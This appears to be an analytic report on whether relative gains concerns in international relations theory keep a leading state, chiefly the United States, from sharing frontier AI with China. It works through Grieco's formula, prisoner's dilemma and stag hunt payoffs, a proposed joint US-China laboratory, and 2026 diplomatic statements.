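# Relative gains concerns as an obstacle to sharing frontier AI with rival states

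## What sharing AI with a rival would involve, and what relative gains are

According to the relative gains argument in international relations theory, a state will turn down a deal that would make it better off if its partner would benefit more, because the partner might one day turn the difference into power over it. Applied to artificial intelligence, the argument predicts that a state with the best AI will not share it with a rival, even when both would benefit. The obvious case in 2026 is the United States and China. In this report, the leader is the state ahead in AI capability, the laggard is the state behind it, and the margin is the distance between them.

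### Weights, methods and joint laboratories

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model that was at the frontier a year ago may now be free to download. Because frontier models are general-purpose, one that can repair a hospital's software can usually also look for ways to break into it. A state that shares such a model for repairs therefore gives the recipient both abilities.

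A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called the model weights. To train the model, the developer runs enormous quantities of text and other data through it and gradually adjusts the weights until the output improves. This takes months and many thousands of specialised chips, but copying the finished file takes hours at most. Anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model. The computing power used to run a model, rather than train it, is called inference compute.

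Capability sharing means deliberately giving another state frontier AI ability, most directly by handing over a model's weights. The recipient then has everything the model can do, almost at once, up to the limit of its inference compute. It can train the model further on its own data, including military data, and remove the refusals that the developer built in. The leader cannot take the copy back and will find it hard to see what the recipient does with it. The recipient still lacks the knowledge of how to make the next model, so the weights become less useful as the frontier advances. They keep some of their usefulness because a strong model can help the recipient write code and run experiments toward a successor.

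Teaching a rival how to build models helps it more slowly, but for longer. The leader's engineers would explain how they select data, which training recipes work and, probably as valuable, which ones they tried and dropped. The laggard would still need its own chips and staff, and months to train a model, but every later model would benefit too. It would gain a great deal if it had plenty of chips but mediocre methods. It would gain less if it had few chips, though better methods also reduce the computing power needed for a given result.

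Some proposals for AI governance favour a joint laboratory, in which both states would supply money and researchers and divide the results on agreed terms. The leader could keep the weights on the premises. The recipient would get whatever the founding agreement allotted to it, plus whatever knowledge its researchers took home, which no agreement controls very well. Each side would also get a close look at the other's progress.

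Several things resemble capability sharing but fall short of it. A company that lets foreign customers use its model over the internet keeps the weights and can cut off access. Chip sales provide hardware for AI, but not the AI itself. Theft transfers capability without the owner's consent; a 2026 White House memo accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). Publishing a model's weights for anyone to download is harder to classify, because a rival state receives them along with everybody else. The legal scholar Kevin Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, described leading Chinese developers as committed to publishing their best models, while the American frontier companies released only less powerful ones. The American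 companies were therefore already giving away some capability, but withholding the models that gave them their lead.

### Two ways of counting a gain

A state's absolute gain from a deal is how much better off it is than with no deal. Its relative gain is its absolute gain minus its partner's. Suppose a shared model for drug research would be worth 2 points to the leader and 5 to the laggard. The leader's absolute gain is 2, and its relative gain is 2 − 5 = −3. The leader would accept the deal if it cared only about absolute gains, but refuse if it cared only about relative gains.

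The second number matters because of anarchy, which in this literature means the absence of any authority above states that could protect them or enforce their agreements, rather than disorder. A state might worry that a partner who gains more from an agreement will spend the gains on an army, a worry that firms do not normally have about their business partners. But the teaching essay *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2025) points out that anarchy cannot be the whole explanation, because it is always present while cooperation between states comes and goes.

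Theorists on both sides of the argument have used the prisoner's dilemma, a simple game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In the version for AI, a leader and a laggard have struck a deal. The leader cooperates by delivering the AI model it promised and defects by delivering a crippled one. The laggard cooperates by giving what it promised in return and keeping to the agreed uses, and otherwise it defects. In each cell the leader's score comes first, and higher is better.

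| | Laggard cooperates | Laggard defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Leader defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the laggard keeps its word, the leader gets 3 by keeping its own and 5 by breaking it. If the laggard breaks its word, the leader gets 0 by keeping its own and 1 by breaking it. The leader therefore does better by breaking the deal in both cases. The same is true for the laggard, so both defect and each gets 1, although each could have had 3. Repeating the game widens this gap. Over three rounds, each side would get 9 if both always cooperated and 3 if both always defected. But repetition alone does not guarantee cooperation. If both sides know which round is the last, both will defect in it, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before.

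So far each state has cared only about its own score. If each instead cares only about its score minus the other's, mutual cooperation is worth 3 − 3 = 0 and mutual defection is worth 1 − 1 = 0. Cheating a cooperating partner is worth +5, and being cheated is worth −5. Defection is still the better choice whatever the other state does, but now neither state has any reason to want the deal. In the ordinary dilemma, an outside enforcer could make cooperation the better choice by fining every breach more than 2 points. No fine would make states that care only about the difference want an agreement, because full compliance leaves them at 0, the same as having no agreement. Real states presumably fall somewhere between these two extremes, and Joseph Grieco's formula covers that range by putting a weight k on the difference.

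The table makes AI sharing look more favorable than it should, because it gives both sides the same 3 for cooperating. A transfer from leader to laggard would probably help the laggard more, as in the drug research example. The table also assumes that both players survive to play again. If either could destroy the other, there might be no later round in which to retaliate against cheating, and the two would be playing a different game, as *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* argues.

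The same essay reports a more radical view from the political scientist R. Harrison Wagner, who argues that every gain is relative because states bargain over divisible things, such as territory, where a larger share for one side always means a smaller share for the other. Model weights fit this picture badly, because a copy takes nothing away from the original, but the leader's margin over the laggard fits it perfectly, since it shrinks by however much the laggard catches up.

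### The dispute of the 1980s and 1990s

The argument about relative gains took its present form in a long debate between neorealists and neoliberal institutionalists. Neorealists, who built on the work of Kenneth Waltz, held that anarchy forces states to watch relative gains, which limits cooperation even when nobody cheats. Neoliberal institutionalists, led by Robert Keohane, accepted anarchy and self-interest but thought that states mostly pursue absolute gains. They saw cheating as the obstacle to cooperation and thought international institutions could reduce the problem, because institutions "provide information, reduce transaction costs, make commitments more credible", as Keohane and Lisa Martin wrote in 1995. Robert Powell objected to the terms of the debate. He argued that concern with relative gains is an effect of the security environment, so theorists should explain how strong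 it is in a given setting instead of assuming it is present or absent.

Three positions on sharing AI come from this debate. The first follows neorealists in opposing sharing because any transfer narrows the leader's margin. The second follows neoliberals in treating cheating as the real obstacle. The third follows Powell, so the answer depends on whether a state could profitably use force with what it gained. Recent writing on AI adds a fourth position, that the leader should offer to share its capability in return for the laggard's restraint in building its own.

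### What the United States and China have agreed

The American and Chinese governments' recent talks on AI have dealt mainly with risk. On 24 September 2026, China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI at a round of their existing trade consultations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, both governments published short statements. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announces a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", or "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. The Chinese statement uses nearly the same words but keeps "AI". Both statements also include a channel through which the governments can contact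 each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which schedule the next exchange "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one.

Neither side promised much. The fact sheet does not define what counts as an incident, as Stan (2026) noted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said at the time that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

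Some reports then dated the start of the dialogue to November. One of them, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet on 11 November, describes no meeting. It relies on a speech Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave in New York the day before, in which he spoke of having established the dialogue and said the two sides would take it further at the leaders' summit in Shenzhen. He also mentioned an expected exchange of "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The speech contained no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

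Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls on both countries to coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control. The next day, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) goes further than either, but BigGo Finance is a news aggregator, and the phrase "minimum guardrails" appears in neither Xinhua's account nor Bessent's remarks.

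It is unclear whether officials also held the separate exchange promised in the September texts. Gilad Abiri's opinion article in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) (roughly, "The US–China AI dialogue: what to discuss next"), still described it on 24 November as planned for that month. As of early December, neither government appears to have published an account of such an exchange. The autumn's documented results are therefore an incident channel with undefined triggers and, according to Bessent, an understanding about humans in military decisions.

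None of these statements mentions handing over weights, teaching training methods or setting up a joint laboratory. The closest they come is the exchange of testing practices. This could pass on a little capability, because a good test for dangerous abilities reveals something about what the sharer's own models can do, but far less than sharing a model would. Both September texts leave "benefits" undefined, and officials may have said more in private. Still, it would be surprising if Washington had offered more, because in the week of the Shenzhen summit the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports these restrictions and Bessent's view that American AI companies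 must keep their technological lead.

### Refusing, refusing for this reason, and being right to refuse

The leading state says it wants to keep its lead, and it does not share its frontier AI. This record isn't enough to confirm the relative gains argument, because that reading treats three questions with different answers as one.

The United States would probably refuse to share frontier AI with China under present conditions, but why it would refuse is much harder to establish. Washington might withhold model weights because sharing them would narrow its lead over China. It might also expect China to break any conditions attached to them, or fear that copies would leak to criminals. The companies that own the models also have a commercial interest in keeping them. All of these motives lead to the same refusal, though officials' statements help a little in telling them apart. According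 to *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails on AI because he wanted to preserve American leadership, which is a fairly open statement of concern about relative gains. However, he was talking about rules for AI at home or abroad, and nobody had proposed a transfer to China.

Powell pointed out in 1991 that the two schools assumed states had different preferences but argued as though they disagreed about conduct, when either set of preferences can lead to the same conduct. Telling the motives apart requires a case in which they would lead a state to act differently, such as a deal that neither side could break but that helped the laggard more. A leader that still refused would be acting on relative gains or some third motive, while one that accepted would show that it had been worried about cheating.

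A government's motive for refusing to share AI does not determine whether refusal is right, and the answer may depend on whether the standard is the leader's security or everyone's. A government can refuse in order to protect its lead and be mistaken, for instance because the rival could never have turned the gain into military power or would have caught up within months anyway. Conversely, a government that keeps its models at home to protect its companies' sales may avoid a military danger it never considered.

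## The case for refusing: any transfer narrows the leader's margin

Neorealists start from Kenneth Waltz's argument in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that when two states could both profit from working together, an insecure state must ask "Who will gain more?" and not just whether both will gain. If the split is two to one, the state with the larger share may use its surplus to damage or destroy the other. This matters even if the partner is not hostile today, because it may have a different government in ten years, and under anarchy nobody could restrain it.

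Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, gave a general account of why states refuse deals that would benefit them. He called states "defensive positionalists" because they compare their gains with other states' gains out of fear of falling behind, and not necessarily out of a desire to come first. He was correcting Oran Young, who had read realists as saying that every state wants the highest possible rank, and Joanne Gowa, who had suggested that a state may try to widen the gap between its own payoff and another's. Grieco allowed that some states do behave in these ways, but he thought all states fear that a partner's larger gain will make the partner stronger.

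A defensive leader in AI would therefore not object to a deal that helped both sides equally, but sharing AI seldom does. The leader already has the model, so handing over a copy adds nothing to its own abilities, while the laggard may save months or years of work. The leader gains only from what the laggard gives in return, so a realist expects almost any transfer to narrow the margin, even one the leader would otherwise welcome.

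### Grieco's formula

Grieco wrote a state's utility, meaning the overall value it puts on a deal, as

U = V − k(W − V)

where V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k is the sensitivity coefficient, the weight the state puts on the difference between them. If k is zero, the state cares only about its own gain.

Suppose the leader supplies a model for designing drugs and the laggard opens its hospital records to the leader's researchers in return. The leader gains 10 and the laggard gains 16, a gap of 6. If the leader weights that gap at k = 1, its utility is 10 − 6 = 4, and it accepts. At k = 2, its utility is 10 − 12 = −2, and it refuses, although the deal would have left it 10 better off in absolute terms. The leader breaks even at k = 10/6, or about 1.67.

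Rearranged, the formula shows that a state accepts a deal as long as W/V is less than 1 + 1/k. At k = 1, it will let its partner gain up to twice as much as it does itself, which is the split in Waltz's warning. The limit falls to 1.5 times as much at k = 2 and 1.1 times at k = 10.

The outcome then depends on k, which Grieco expected to rise as a relationship moves from a "pluralistic security community", a group of states with real assurance that they will not fight one another, toward something close to war. He also expected it to be higher when the partner is a long-term adversary, when the issue is security rather than prosperity, and when the state's own relative power has been declining. Finally, k rises if the gains convert easily into capability in the field the deal covers, and if that capability carries over into other fields. (Robert Powell's account depends on a related condition,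 whether a state would gain by using force.) Grieco held that k stays above zero even between allies, because an ally may not remain one.

Most of these conditions would give the United States a high k in deciding whether to share frontier AI with China. The two are long-term rivals, both treat AI as a security matter, and a general-purpose model carries over into other fields almost by definition. How easily the gains become military power is disputed. The same conditions would give the United States a much lower k toward Britain, so the argument does not predict that a leader will refuse everyone.

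Without some such list, the formula could explain any decision, because nobody can observe k directly. When a deal favours a state's partner, a large enough k would account for a refusal and a small enough k for an acceptance. An acceptance does at least put an upper limit on k, since a leader that took the 10 and 16 split must have had a k below 1.67. A refusal puts a lower limit on k only if relative gains were the leader's sole reason for refusing, which is seldom clear.

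### Two gaps in the formula

The political scientist Robert Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, accepted realist assumptions but thought that Grieco had drawn too gloomy a conclusion from them. He first pointed out that the formula is more permissive than the rule Grieco gave in words. According to the rule, a state stays out of an arrangement if it expects its partners to gain more. Lieshout's counterexample has a state gaining 25 while its partner gains 60. With k at 0.7 the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, so the state accepts a deal in which its partner gets more than twice as much. The drug-research deal at k = 1 is another example.​

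The rule therefore overstates the argument. Relative gains are a cost that a large enough absolute gain can outweigh, unless k is very high.

Lieshout's second objection matters more for AI. Grieco's calculation leaves out what will happen if the state refuses. A state may resent that an ally will gain far more than it does from fighting a common enemy, but it will still join the alliance if the alternative is certain destruction. The same comparison applies when the stakes are lower. If the laggard will build an equivalent model within six months anyway, a leader that refuses to share protects six months of margin, and W should count only what the laggard gains by getting the model early.

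Lieshout also expected k to depend on how far apart two states are in power. A much stronger state isn't alarmed by the other's gains, but near parity even a small gain looks like a threat. A leader well ahead in AI would then be more willing to share than one only slightly ahead. This is plausible for most kinds of power, but less so for AI, where a laggard can catch up by copying a file.

### The evidence from trade

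Grieco tested his argument on the Tokyo Round codes, which were agreements on non-tariff barriers (obstacles to imports other than import taxes) produced by international trade negotiations that ended in 1979. The codes covered technical standards, import licensing, customs valuation, government procurement and subsidies, among other things, according to Grey's *The GATT "Codes" on "Non-Tariff Measures"*. In *Cooperation among Nations* (1990), Grieco examined how the codes had worked between 1980 and 1987: whether governments complied, how they settled disputes and how they wrote further rules. He concentrated on the United States and the European Community and drew on unpublished archival material. He concluded that concern about who would gain more explained their dealings better than the neoliberal account did.

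He chose the case because it should have favored his opponents. Rich democracies trading with one another had little reason to fear attack, so if concerns about relative gains hindered cooperation even there, they would presumably hinder it between enemies too. His 1988 article mentioned similar cases. European plans for a monetary union broke down between 1972 and 1976 partly because Britain, France, Ireland and Italy thought West Germany was gaining too much while they bore too much of the burden. Norway resisted Nordic trade cooperation for most of the 1950s and 1960s, and dropped its opposition when it worried less about getting a satisfactory share of the gains alongside Sweden.

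These cases show that governments quarrel over shares, but not that they do so out of fear for their security. Grieco himself cited Norway and Sweden as one of his two examples of a security community. Norway can hardly have feared that Sweden would use its gains from trade to attack it. Norway is at least as likely to have wanted a better bargain, as either party to an ordinary contract would.

In *International Theories of Cooperation Among Nations*, a review that covered Grieco's book, Helen Milner (1992) credited the recent literature with defining cooperation clearly and offering at least six hypotheses about what encourages it. But she thought it relied too heavily on anarchy and almost ignored domestic politics. In the trade codes case, a European government that rejected an American proposal on procurement may have been protecting its own suppliers, who would have lobbied against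 the proposal however little the Americans stood to gain. AI companies could lobby against a transfer in the same way.

The Tokyo Round evidence therefore gives only modest support to the claim that a leader would refuse to share AI for security reasons. Grieco noted that neoliberals looking for a hard test of their theory would choose military dealings between East and West, and frontier AI is a close modern equivalent. If the United States did give China a frontier model, realists would find it hard to explain.

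### Who makes the argument about AI

The worry extends even to joint research on AI safety. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, warn that cooperation could "differentially advance" a rival's strategic AI capabilities. The rival might apply the results, or learn from the knowledge and resources the leader contributed. Safety research carries this risk because some safety methods also make models more capable. The paper's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers.

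Bucknall and colleagues distinguish this concern from the worry that joint work will advance the whole frontier, which a leader might also oppose because it would prefer to have the new capabilities to itself. They think some cooperation between rivals may still be suitable, such as research on shared protocols and on verifying what AI developers are doing. They note that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. The early designs were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. A transfer of this kind leaves the leader's margin about where it was because it doesn't give the recipient more warheads, but few parts of a frontier model are as easy to separate from the rest.

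In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, the economists Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) define each state's security as its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's capability, where the "rivalry coefficient" ψ (psi) is greater than zero. In this model, a state becomes less secure if it slows down to make its AI safer and its rival does not, so both states race and cut safety to the minimum. They assume that states care about relative capability in this way and do not offer evidence for it.

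Catalini and colleagues' coefficient ψ is closely related to Grieco's k. Multiplying out Grieco's formula gives U = (1 + k)V − kW, so a state counts each point of its partner's gain as a loss of k/(1 + k) points of its own. This fraction, which corresponds to ψ, is one half at k = 1, two thirds at k = 2, and 10/16 at the break-even point in the drug-research deal. It stays below 1 however large k becomes. ψ can exceed 1, so Catalini and colleagues' formula can also describe a state that would give up a point of its own capability to take less than a point from its rival.

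The two formulas differ more in what they count. V and W in Grieco's formula can include any kind of gain, such as money or better medicine, while Catalini and colleagues count only AI capability. A leader that hands over a model it already has gains no capability, while the laggard gains some. Any positive ψ in their formula then makes the leader less secure, however much the laggard pays in cash. They did not set out to analyse sharing, but their formula gives the case for refusing in its purest form. It also shows that this case assumes nothing the laggard could offer matters except AI capability.

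American officials have been open about wanting to stay ahead. In September 2026 Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisted that the United States was leading China and would continue to do so, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). The paper also cites the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress and in 2024 recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as the most competent people. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, which competes with Chinese developers, wrote of the importance of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". The second half of that phrase expresses concern about relative gains more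 clearly, since slowing a rival does not in itself make anyone at home better off.

Policy is better evidence than slogans because a state has to give something up to carry it out. Bucknall and colleagues describe the American restrictions on chip sales to China as explicitly designed to protect an American advantage in AI, and the restrictions reduce American chipmakers' sales. Grieco's formula can account for this choice. If a ban lowers the leader's payoff by 2 and the laggard's by 6, then at k = 1 the leader's utility is −2 + 4 = 2, so it imposes the ban. But a state that accepts a loss to set its rival back is hard to describe as merely defensive, unless it expects the rival to overtake it otherwise.

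Chinese leaders have spoken differently in public. In Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen summit, Xi spoke of AI's safety risks and not of a lead. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than AGI. China may still care about relative gains, because a laggard usually gains more from sharing than the leader does. A Chinese government that cared a great deal about its relative position would therefore have good reason to favour cooperation. Its attitude would be easier to judge if the United States asked for help in a field where China was ahead.

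### Copies and compounding leads

The case for refusing is stronger for AI than it was for trade because a shared model cannot be recalled. A government that regrets a trade concession can usually withdraw it and stop the other side's gains from growing. A leader that regrets sharing a model's weights can only withhold the next model. Waltz worried about what a partner might want in the future, and a leader sharing weights has to judge that at the time of the transfer.

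The other feature is that AI can help build better AI. Rendall and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which AI systems speed up research on their successors, which then speed it up further, with similar effects on chip design and production. They think the work coding agents do for AI developers may already show an early stage of this. If so, sharing a model gives the laggard faster research as well as the model's present abilities.

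Suppose the leader's capability starts at 100 and the laggard's at 50, and both double every year. After three years they stand at 800 and 400, a margin of 400. If the leader instead shares a model at the start that lifts the laggard to 90, they stand at 800 and 720 after three years, and the margin is only 80. A transfer that raised the laggard by 40 points at the start has therefore narrowed the leader's margin by 320 points.

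This calculation slightly overstates the argument. The leader's 800 is twice the laggard's 400, just as 100 was twice 50, so if power depends on the ratio between the two states, three years of growth have not increased the leader's loss from sharing. By that measure, the loss grows only if the more capable state also improves at a faster rate, as believers in a self-reinforcing cycle expect. If that continued long enough, the leader would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all other states. A leader that expected to reach that point would give up a great deal to avoid helping a rival get there first.

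A lead might not keep growing this way, because new ideas still have to pass through procurement and production, which AI may not speed up nearly as much as research. Espionage could also wipe out an advantage soon after it appeared, so refusing to share may protect less than it seems to. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that even the winner of a race would not obviously gain a decisive advantage over the losers.

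If the lead would grow until the laggard could no longer catch up, refusing also becomes more dangerous. A state that expects to fall permanently under another's control has a strong reason to race, steal or strike while it still can. Rendall and colleagues warn that even a mistaken fear of a first strike could make states quick to use force in a crisis. Peter Liberman's *Trading with the Enemy* (1996) similarly argued that a state that cuts back economic cooperation for the sake of its security must consider how far the resulting conflict will aggravate the threat. Grieco's formula leaves this danger out because it sets the value of no deal at zero. At k = 2, the drug-research deal was worth −2 to the leader, so it refused. If refusing would set off a race that the leader valued at −5, the same leader would do better to accept the deal.

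## The case that cheating is the real obstacle, not the margin

A leader might turn down the drug-research deal because it expects the laggard to take the model and then withhold its hospital records, not because it minds how much the laggard would gain. If neoliberals are right that fear of cheating is the usual obstacle, better enforcement could make some sharing of AI possible even between rivals.

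Keohane, in *After Hegemony* (1984), deliberately started from realist premises and argued that realist pessimism does not follow from them. His states are rational and selfish, but they judge a deal only by their own welfare, which sets k at zero in Grieco's formula. Such states can fail to cooperate even when all would gain, because they lack information or cannot hold one another to a promise. A failed negotiation therefore does not prove that their interests conflicted. Keohane's example is Romeo and Juliet, who wanted the same thing and died because a friar failed to deliver a message.

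Keohane's remedy was the international regime, an agreed set of principles, rules and decision-making procedures for one area of policy. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, summarised the reasoning before criticising it: explicit rules make clear what counts as cheating, monitoring exposes it, and regular dealings across many issues give a cheat more to lose. A regime for sharing AI might list the permitted uses of a model, let inspectors into data centres, and make access to the next model depend on what they find. But Keohane predicted substantial cooperation among advanced market economies, a much easier setting than relations between military rivals.

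Axelrod, in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), applied similar reasoning to the United States and the Soviet Union. He had invited game theorists to submit computer programs to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another, with the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 used earlier. The simplest entry, Tit for Tat, won. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. It won again in a second, larger tournament, although every entrant knew the results of the first.

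Axelrod thought such cooperation depended more on a lasting relationship than on trust. On the western front in the First World War, soldiers often refrained from shelling the enemy's ration wagons because the enemy could shell theirs in return. The same small units faced each other for long periods, so either side could punish a breach.

Tit for Tat never scored more than the player it was facing, and "Don't be envious" was one of Axelrod's recommendations to national leaders. That is good advice in a tournament that ranks programs by total points and gives nobody a way to use points to hurt an opponent, but realists doubt that it is good advice for states. Grieco argued in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* that neoliberals had misread how anarchy discourages cooperation, and so had answered only part of the realist case.

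Axelrod and Keohane (1985), in *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy*, named mutual interests, the prospect of future dealings and the number of players as major influences on cooperation, but added that perceptions are often decisive. With AI, a government might retaliate against a partner because it wrongly believed the partner had a secret model.

### How much patience cooperation takes

Suppose the leader and the laggard play the prisoner's dilemma every year, with no known final year, and each stops cooperating for good once the other cheats. The discount factor, δ (delta), is the value a state puts on a payoff next year as a fraction of the same payoff now. It is low if the state is impatient or doubts that the relationship will last.

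A state that always cooperates gets 3 every year, which is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. A state that cheats gets 5 once and 1 every year afterwards, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good as cheating when

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

Cooperation can last if each state values next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's. Under Tit for Tat, that fraction must be at least two thirds, because a state could cheat, accept one year of punishment, and then cheat again.

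Putting Grieco's formula into the same game changes only the payoffs for cheating and being cheated. Mutual cooperation is still worth 3 and mutual defection 1, since the two sides' scores are equal in both cases. Successful cheating, however, is now worth 5 + 5k, because the cheat also values having left its partner with nothing. With permanent retaliation, as in the first calculation, the condition becomes

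δ ≥ (2 + 5k)/(4 + 5k)

This is about 0.78 at k = 1 and 0.86 at k = 2. It approaches 1 as k grows but never reaches it, so as long as both sides gain equally when they comply, concern with relative gains makes cooperation harder but does not rule it out.

The threshold also limits how long cheating can go unnoticed. In Fearon's version of the repeated game, a state that cheats keeps getting the higher payoff until its partner detects the breach and responds. For a state that values next year's payoff at 90 per cent of this year's, the limits are as follows.

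| k | Lowest discount factor that sustains cooperation | Longest delay before detection and response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 6.6 years |
| 1 | 0.78 | 2.4 years |
| 2 | 0.86 | 1.5 years |
| 10 | 0.96 | 4 months |

The more a state cares about relative gains, the faster inspectors must detect cheating. The table also understates the difficulty, because it assumes that retaliation will still hurt. Axelrod warned that a victim must be able to detect violations before they accumulate so much that its response no longer deters them. The leader can retaliate only by withholding the next model, which may not hurt a laggard that has already used the first one to build its own successor. The two states could divide a deal into many small transfers, each worth less than the ones still to come, but handing over a frontier model is a single large transfer.

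Unequal gains are a more serious difficulty for neoliberals. If mutual compliance gives the leader 3 and the laggard 4, with everything else unchanged, the leader values compliance at 3 − k. At k = 1, it needs a discount factor of at least 0.89 to comply. At k = 2, it values compliance at 1, the same as having no deal, so no amount of patience or inspection will make it keep its word.

*Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (Babic and Wong 2026) argues that AI is better described by the stag hunt, a more hopeful game than the prisoner's dilemma. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. Neither has a reason to desert a partner who is sure to stay, so they need confidence in each other, which Babic and Wong want international institutions to provide by monitoring and settling disputes. This works if each hunter cares only about his own catch.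 Suppose a share of the stag is worth 3, a rabbit 1 and catching nothing 0. By Grieco's formula, a hunter who deserts a loyal partner gets 1 + k, where k measures how much he cares about the gap between their payoffs. Once k exceeds 2, deserting is better than staying, and the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma again.

### A jointly owned laboratory

The leading country could cheat on a sharing agreement by handing over last year's model, claiming it was its best, and keeping the better one secret. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, proposed a joint laboratory to solve this problem. They point out that copying a model costs almost nothing, so the country ahead could let the other catch up immediately, and neither would gain a decisive military advantage from having the best AI. A mutual promise to share would not be credible, because either country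 could develop a better model in secret. But if they jointly ran the best laboratory in the world, each would know that it had access to the best model.

They rejected disarmament modeled on nuclear treaties. A country that scraps missiles can spend the money on something else, but one that gives up frontier AI also gives up its uses in medicine and science.

Their laboratory would merge a leading company from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and both governments would channel their AI investments into it. It would build one base model and adapt it into American and Chinese versions, each suited to that country's politics and values. Goldstein and Salib also want the two countries to split inference compute roughly equally, since having the best model is of little use to a country with "10,000 times less compute" than its rival. Here they concede a good deal to the realist, because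 if only absolute gains mattered, a country with few chips would still be glad to have the model.

An equal split would preserve the balance of power, as intended, only if the two sides were already roughly equal. Suppose the leader starts with 75 units of inference compute and the laggard with 25, and joint investment raises the total to 160. If each then gets 80, the leader gains 5 and the laggard gains 55. By Grieco's formula, the leader's utility is 5 − 50k, so it refuses if k is above 0.1. Perfect inspection would not change this result, because neither side cheats in the example.

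The example leaves out whatever the leader would gain from better models and from avoiding a race, and avoiding a race is the larger part of Goldstein and Salib's case. A month earlier, in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) had compared the competition to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser a bullet in the head. Two runners at the starting line should agree to cancel it, but a runner who starts half a mile from the finish, with an opponent ten miles away, may reasonably run. Goldstein and Salib also accept that if each step ahead is worth more than the last, a country has more reason to race the further ahead it is.

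The proposal therefore gives a realist state at rough parity a good reason to cooperate, because it might lose. Lieshout expected k to be highest near parity, but an equal split between equals leaves little difference for k to multiply. The proposal offers much less to a leader well ahead. Goldstein and Salib write that cooperation's "only cost is giving up a shot at ruling the world", but a defensive leader with no wish to rule anybody would still give up a margin that it thinks keeps it safe.

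The joint laboratory doesn't remove the suspicion of cheating either, because each country would wonder whether the other had a better laboratory elsewhere. Goldstein and Salib reply that building the very best models will probably take industrial capacity too large to hide, and that the two countries would need transparency only about those models. That would make inspection easier, unless methods improve so much that a small, hidden laboratory can keep up. But Goldstein and Salib also counted at least four American companies at the frontier before DeepSeek's breakthrough, and a merger involving one of them would leave at least three outside. The joint laboratory would have to stay ahead of those companies too, or Washington would have to hold them back.

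### When there is far more to go round

States might care less about how the gains were divided if the gains were enormous. Drexler (2024), in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, imagines two parties dividing a stock of resources and compares a case where AI increases the stock by half with one where AI multiplies it by a thousand. He assumes logarithmic utility, so every doubling of a party's resources adds the same amount to its utility.

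Suppose two parties each start with half the stock of wealth. If the stock grows by half, a party that keeps its 50 per cent share becomes 1.5 times as rich, and one that seizes 90 per cent becomes 2.7 times as rich. If the stock grows a thousandfold, the figures are 1,000 and 1,800. If each doubling of wealth is equally valuable, the fair share is worth about 0.6 doublings in the first case and 10 in the second. Seizing the larger share adds about 0.85 of a doubling in both cases, but a party that tries and fails has far more to lose in the second. If failure left it with no growth, the attempt would be worth making at a 41 per cent chance of success in the first case, but only at 92 per cent in the second. Drexler thinks that real people would care even less about the extra share than this logarithmic measure implies, since few would risk a life-changing windfall to double it.

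This calculation treats resources as something to enjoy and ignores the realist's worry about what a rival could do with them. A state with 90 per cent of a vastly larger stock might be able to take the other 10 per cent whenever it liked. If a decisive strategic advantage were worth another ten doublings to whoever won it, a 48 per cent chance of success would justify trying to win it. The odds would have to be better if failure meant living under the rival's control.

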